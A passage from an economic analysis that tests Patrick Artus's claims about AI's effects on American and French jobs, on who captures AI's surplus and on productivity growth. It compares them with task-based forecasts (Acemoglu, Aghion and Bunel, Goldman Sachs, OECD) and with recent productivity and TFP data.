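Three months of data can't support this reading. Employment in a sector also changes with factors such as interest rates, government budgets and company mergers, and monthly estimates may be revised. The numbers are also small. Finance employs around 9 million Americans, so 20,000 jobs are about 0.2% of the total. More seriously, the classification seems to depend on the result it should explain. Professional services include lawyers, accountants and consultants, whose work a language model can partly do. If the sector had lost 61,000 jobs, it would have fitted just as well in the group where AI replaces workers.

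Another problem is that American statistics count construction as goods production. Builders hired to put up data centres would therefore appear in the table as workers whom AI complements, even if none of them used it. Furman estimates that the AI boom, including the rise in share prices, has reduced American unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points through higher demand. That is roughly half a million people, far more than any of the movements in the table. These jobs could disappear if the boom ended, regardless of AI's effect on productivity.

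The figures don't show Artus's January pattern either. Of the 232,000 jobs added in the three growing sectors, 61% were in goods production and professional services, which aren't typical destinations for unskilled workers. Net changes also don't show where workers went. A bank clerk who lost her job in June may have become a nurse, taken a warehouse job or retired. Testing his argument would require following individual workers and comparing what they produced, or at least earned, before and after changing jobs.

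The evidence is better for the first half of the argument, that AI displaces people. In June 2026 the ECB published an econometric analysis of American occupations, which found that AI had widened the gap in employment growth between those at high and low risk of being replaced by it. INSEE reports that employment in IT activities is falling in both the United States and France, although digital investment adds much less to French growth. A fall in both countries despite this difference makes a purely American explanation less likely, but earlier overhiring could also have caused it. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that empirical studies cannot determine AI's overall effect on jobs.

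### Who receives the gain?

In December 2025, Artus and Gravet predicted that a few companies would share the market for AI models and could charge high prices, taking the surplus that AI creates at the expense of the firms using it. They thought this was less true of models specialised for one task. By September 2026, they were leaving open how competitive the market would be.

High prices for AI don't necessarily reduce the economy's gain from it. Suppose a bank can save €100 with an AI service that costs €20 to supply, for a gain of €80. At a price of €20, the bank keeps the whole gain, and at €90, the developer gets €70 and the bank €10. The bank buys the service either way, so the economy saves the same resources.

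This changes when customers differ, for example if the bank is joined by an insurer that would save €50 and a builder that would save €30. At a price of €20 all three buy, and the total gain is €120. A developer that has to charge everyone the same price would earn €60 by charging €50 and selling to the bank and the insurer, but €70 by charging €90 and selling only to the bank, so it will prefer €90. The insurer and the builder then don't buy, and the total gain falls to €80. So market power can slow adoption, starting with the firms that have least to gain from AI. Developers can avoid losing these customers by selling cheaper models alongside expensive ones, or by charging according to use, so that small users pay less.

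Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for firms now. Only 9% of the French firms that don't use AI cite its cost, compared with 17% of those that do. The 17% deserves more attention, since heavier use brings larger bills. Firms that say they have no use for AI can also mean that they have no use worth the price. Job-Bazille (2026), who shares Artus's concern about reallocation, warns in *Artificial intelligence*, a Crédit Agricole analysis, that AI's cost could slow its spread.

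Artus's prediction is also hard to reconcile with another in the same note, that developers' return on capital will fall. The two can both be true if developers' profits grow but their capital grows faster. If a company's profit rises from €20 to €60 while its capital rises from €100 to €500, its profit triples but its return drops from 20% to 12%. In that case, much of the money passes through the developers to the companies that sell them chips and electricity, whose shares Artus and Gravet recommended. But if the return fell below the cost of raising capital, the developers' shareholders would in effect be subsidising everyone else, and developers could hardly be said to have captured the surplus.

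In September, Artus and Gravet observed that American profits had grown very strongly while employees' purchasing power had stagnated. Their profit data cover non-financial companies as a whole, which puts developers, suppliers and most users of AI together. They therefore can't show which of them is gaining, and if the users' profits are rising too, that would count against the December prediction. What the data do show is a division between companies and employees, which follows a simple rule when wages and output are measured with the same price index:

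real wage growth ≈ labour productivity growth + growth of labour's share of income

When productivity rises and real wages don't, labour's share of income must fall. In *Les différences entre l'économie des Etats-Unis et l'économie de la zone euro*, Artus (2025) calculates that American real wages rose by only 42% as much as productivity between early 1999 and mid-2025. At that rate, a 10% rise in productivity brings a 4.2% rise in wages, and labour's share shrinks by about 5%. Stagnant wages in 2026 may be partly due to AI, but they continue a pattern that is at least a quarter of a century old.

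The division of income can still affect how much an economy produces. In *Six questions concernant les perspectives économiques et les perspectives de marché*, Artus and Gravet (2026) write that the richest tenth of Americans by income increased their spending by 18.7% in a year, and everyone else by 0.5%. They conclude that American growth depends on the stock market, because the richest own most of the shares. If AI's gains go mainly to shareholders, demand will depend even more on share prices, and firms that fear a crash may put off investing.

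Europe's gain also depends on which country the money goes to. Genre and Parpais point out that companies outside Europe could receive part of the spending on AI and part of the gains. If a French bank saves €100 and pays an American developer €90 for the service, the total gain is as large as in the example above, but most of it becomes American income.

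## How do his views compare with the forecasts and with the data so far?

Published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth range from almost nothing to a larger boost than electricity gave. Artus and Gravet used Goldman Sachs's figures on AI investment in September 2026, but they cite no forecast and give no number when they argue that AI raises labour productivity growth and lowers TFP growth. The comparisons below are therefore not Artus's own, and they concern the direction of the effects more than their size.

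### Counting tasks

Several forecasters start from individual tasks, such as drafting a letter or answering a customer. The best-known calculation is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, repeat it with different inputs:

TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in tasks AI could help with × share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

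If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the same output takes 0.1% fewer resources.

Acemoglu estimates that AI could help with tasks worth 19.9% of GDP but would be worth its cost in only 23% of them, which leaves tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. It would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour is 57% of their total cost, so they would become about 15% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a TFP gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

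| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, baseline | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with (share of GDP) | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of these where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

Aghion and Bunel call their estimate of 0.68 points a year a median, but they calculated it from one chosen set of inputs. It is almost ten times Acemoglu's figure, and about half of that difference (in logarithms) comes from the first row of the table. The 60% comes from a 2023 paper by IMF economists, who looked at the abilities each job requires, whereas Acemoglu used a study of tasks. An accountant can have a highly exposed job and still spend half the day on things AI can't do, so 60% of GDP is probably too high.

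Their other two changes are easier to defend. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu in effect keeps it fixed for a decade. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the 23% to about 50%. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of a 40% gain for analysts and a 14% gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel replace the 14% with 25% for the customer service staff, whose gains grew after the first month, and add a study in which programmers gained 56%.

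Goldman Sachs was more optimistic. According to Capital Riesgo's *AI as a productivity shock*, the bank first forecast that AI would add 7% to world GDP over a decade and about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth in advanced economies. In 2024 it still expected a 15% gain in American labour productivity, according to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*. The bank attributed the gap between its forecast and Acemoglu's to different assumptions about how much AI will automate and how well displaced workers will be re-employed. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually automate 25% of all work tasks. Replacing 4.6% with 25% in Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 3.8%, which would raise labour productivity by perhaps 6%. The rest of the 15% has to come from larger savings per task and new work for displaced people.

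Artus's worry about low-skilled jobs matters most for the task formula, which assumes that workers displaced by AI will be as productive in their new jobs as they were before. If they end up in warehouses, as he predicted in January 2026, the formula overstates the productivity gain. The error is larger for Goldman's forecast than for Acemoglu's because Goldman's assumes that more workers change jobs.

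### From TFP to output per hour

Forecasts of TFP and forecasts of labour productivity aren't directly comparable. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024) converts one into the other by multiplying TFP growth by 1.5. The multiplier comes from growth accounting with two inputs:

labour productivity growth = capital's share × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth

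In the long run, firms invest enough for capital to grow about as fast as output. Capital per hour then grows at the same rate as labour productivity, and the equation becomes:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − capital's share)

With a capital share of one third, this gives 1.5. It also explains why Acemoglu's 0.7% for TFP goes with 1.1% for GDP.

All figures in the table are extra percentage points a year over about ten years, and an asterisk marks those converted with this multiplier.

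| Forecast | Economy | TFP growth | Labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Advanced economies | 1.0* | 1.5 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | United States | 0.07 | 0.1* |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, tasks | Advanced economies | 0.07–1.24 | 0.1–1.9* |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, past revolutions | Europe and United States | 0.5–0.9* | 0.8–1.3 |
| OECD, 2025 | Highly exposed countries | 0.3–0.9* | 0.4–1.3 |
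| IMF, 2025, fast adoption | World | 0.24 | 0.4 (GDP) |

The row on past revolutions is based on historical growth rates rather than tasks. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will raise labour productivity growth as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, from 1.8% to 3.1%, or as digital technology did in the United States after 1995, from 1.4% to 2.2%. In both cases the acceleration ended once the technology had spread. In IMF simulations summarised by BNP Paribas, slow adoption cuts the ten-year GDP gain from 4% to about 1.3%.

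The forecasts from before 2025 are already out of date, and at least one has since gone up. *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimated that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and the OECD's 2025 range goes up to 1.3. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, which reviews this work, estimates that the gains in other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller than in the United States because of their mix of industries and slower adoption. Artus gives similar reasons for Europe's lag.

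In every row, TFP and labour productivity rise together. In the task-based forecasts they must, because the formula counts only tasks in which AI saves more than it costs. Artus's combination of higher labour productivity growth and lower TFP growth can occur for a while, but the equation above shows why it would be hard to sustain. If labour productivity grew by 2.5% a year with no TFP growth, capital per hour would have to grow by 7.5% a year, ignoring energy and tokens. After 14 years, each unit of output would require twice as much capital, and the return on capital would have roughly halved. Investors would stop funding this long before then, unless equipment kept getting cheaper, which would itself be technical progress in the firms that make it.

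Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same investment boom. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and may spend double that in 2026. Spending that much would risk bankruptcy unless the firms expected profits to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this spending makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This figure reflects the firms' expectations, which could be wrong.

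*Selon Anthropic, l'IA pourrait faire bondir le PIB US de 32 %* describes three scenarios for 2030 from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. They range from an effect like the internet's to a transformation that raises American GDP by 32%, to $44.4 trillion. Spread over four years, the top scenario implies growth of about 7% a year, several times any forecast in the table. Anthropic also warns of lower pay and high unemployment among knowledge workers, some of whom might retrain as electricians or nurses. Artus, by contrast, expects no overall loss of employment.

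### Forecasts built on old chatbots

Most of the savings estimates in the task formula come from studies of the chatbots and coding assistants available by 2023, which helped a person do a job a little faster. CaixaBank Research points out that many such studies predate agents that complete whole tasks on their own, and treats the measured gains as a minimum. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR mostly tests software tasks, and a firm still has to check the results, but a saving of 27% looks low for a task that an agent can do from start to finish.

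Changing that one input matters less than one might expect. If AI saved 80% of the labour cost in Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, the TFP gain would still be only about 2.1% over ten years. If AI also became worth its cost in 80% of the tasks it could help with, the gain would be 7.3%, slightly above Aghion and Bunel's baseline. Better models therefore raise the forecast mainly by making more tasks worth automating. (The formula is also less accurate for changes this large.)

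American spending on tokens suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is already too low. He estimates that AI will produce total savings of 0.7% of GDP after ten years. Spending on tokens is already about 0.3% of GDP, and firms won't keep spending that much unless they save at least as much. Some of the spending is experimental and may stop, but if it tripled and lasted, it would exceed the savings he estimates.

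The same spending also supports Artus, because forecasts that leave it out are too high, and the error grows as token use spreads. The 27% and 40% savings measure how much more workers get done, without subtracting what the firm pays for the AI. If a firm saves €15 of labour and spends €5 on tokens, it loses a third of the gain. A firm would make a loss from using AI only if it spent more than it saved.

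### Why has American productivity accelerated?

American output per hour grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 1.3% from 2014 to 2019, according to Bensaidani. The 2.4% rate matches Artus's figure for growth before the financial crisis, although his figure is for output per worker. Three years is a short period, but if this pace lasts, the slowdown he set out to explain is over in the United States.

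Bensaidani thinks AI arrived too recently to explain the acceleration in productivity. He attributes it mainly to earlier investment, citing an IMF finding that the gains are concentrated in the sectors that invest most in intellectual property. He also cites more business start-ups, more workers changing jobs, and remote work, which accounted for 27% of paid working days in 2025, up from 6.2% in 2016–2019. Remote work is the weakest of these explanations. Moving people out of the office raises productivity once, so it can explain fast growth as late as 2025 only if firms took years to learn how to manage it. A French commentary, Atlantico's *Productivité US en accélération, IA et énergie redessinent la croissance* (2026), credits AI and energy instead.

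A rough calculation supports Bensaidani. Three years of growth 1.1 percentage points faster would raise output by about 3.3%, or about $1 trillion a year in a $32 trillion economy. Token spending was growing sixfold a year to reach $100 billion in 2026, so it was probably below $20 billion in 2025. For AI use to explain the whole acceleration, each dollar spent on tokens would have had to produce more than $50 of output. That isn't believable for an average firm, even if the spending figures miss a good deal of AI use.

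AI could also have raised productivity through demand, since busy firms get more out of their existing staff. Furman estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, data-centre construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Investment in data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 point of that was spent on imported equipment. He estimates that construction and the rise in share prices together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. Output per worker would then be about 0.3% higher, which is small compared with 3.3%, though his simulation begins only in mid-2024. He also sees a few signs that AI is raising productivity on the supply side, but he calls them small and debatable and leaves them out of his estimate.

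His figures also weaken Artus's premise that AI makes capital grow very fast. American private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–2024 to 16.1%. Construction of factories, offices and warehouses fell sharply. Some of the money going into AI would otherwise have paid for other capital, so total capital has grown less than AI investment suggests.

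### Is American TFP growing?

One American figure appears to strongly support Artus. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. This measure grew by just 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

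But Artus is right about the cause only if most of the missing 2.4 points come from AI-related inputs. By the earlier estimate, AI equipment contributes half a point at most, and less if it replaces other investment. The rest has to come from other capital, a more skilled workforce, or more intensive use of workers and machines. CSIS favours the last explanation, which would mean that much of the productivity growth would disappear in the next downturn. One year of TFP data is also very noisy.

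The figure is also hard to reconcile with Bensaidani's explanation. If start-ups, remote work and the spillovers from old investments had made firms more efficient, adjusted TFP should have grown along with labour productivity. But it may have done so in 2023 and 2024, before the four quarters that CSIS describes.

Another explanation is the productivity J-curve, which Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, applies to AI. Suppose a firm with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual work for a year to reorganise it around AI. Sales fall by about 5% while the wage bill stays the same, so measured TFP falls by about 5%. The firm has produced a better way of working, but the accounts don't count it as output. When the five return and the new system works, measured TFP rises above where it started.

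Electricity followed a similar course. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a single turning shaft. The large gains came only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when each machine got its own motor and firms could arrange the factory around the work. On this account, Artus would be right that AI lowers TFP growth, but only at first, before it rebounds.

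Liberty Street Economics reports that AI demand has pushed up component prices for two years, and that the increases are now reaching consumer electronics. So far, that doesn't fit Warsh's hope of growth without inflation.

### Where the gains are showing up

If AI is already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. In computer programming, where employment is falling in both the United States and France, INSEE finds that value added is still rising, so value added per worker is increasing. Boursorama's *L'intelligence artificielle de plus en plus présente dans les bureaux européens* (2026) reports that the ECB has found faster productivity growth in fields such as programming and data analysis in the euro area, where more than half of employees now use AI at work. These industries also invested heavily in software before ChatGPT, so AI may not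 be the only cause.

The digital sector is also small, at 8.3% of the American economy. Its annual productivity growth would have had to rise by about 13 points to explain, by itself, a 1.1-point acceleration in the whole economy's productivity growth.

There is little evidence so far that AI has raised productivity outside the technology sector. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, finds that revenue per employee is rising at the Magnificent Seven but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. He concludes that there is still no sign of AI raising productivity growth (Guillaud, 2026, *Toujours aucun signe indiquant que l'IA stimule la croissance de la productivité*). Revenue per employee is a poor guide to American output per hour, because these companies employ people and sell all over the world. But the figures suggest that the makers of AI have gained more so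 far than its users. Genre and Parpais also found that few of the French generative AI users they surveyed reported a large gain.

The ECB's vice-president said in December 2026 that rapid adoption of AI could add 0.4 points to euro-area productivity growth, according to Business AM's *Une adoption plus rapide de l'IA pourrait considérablement accroître la productivité* (2026). That is at the bottom of the OECD's range for highly exposed countries, but it would roughly double the rate at which euro-area output per worker has grown since 2010 according to Artus's figures.
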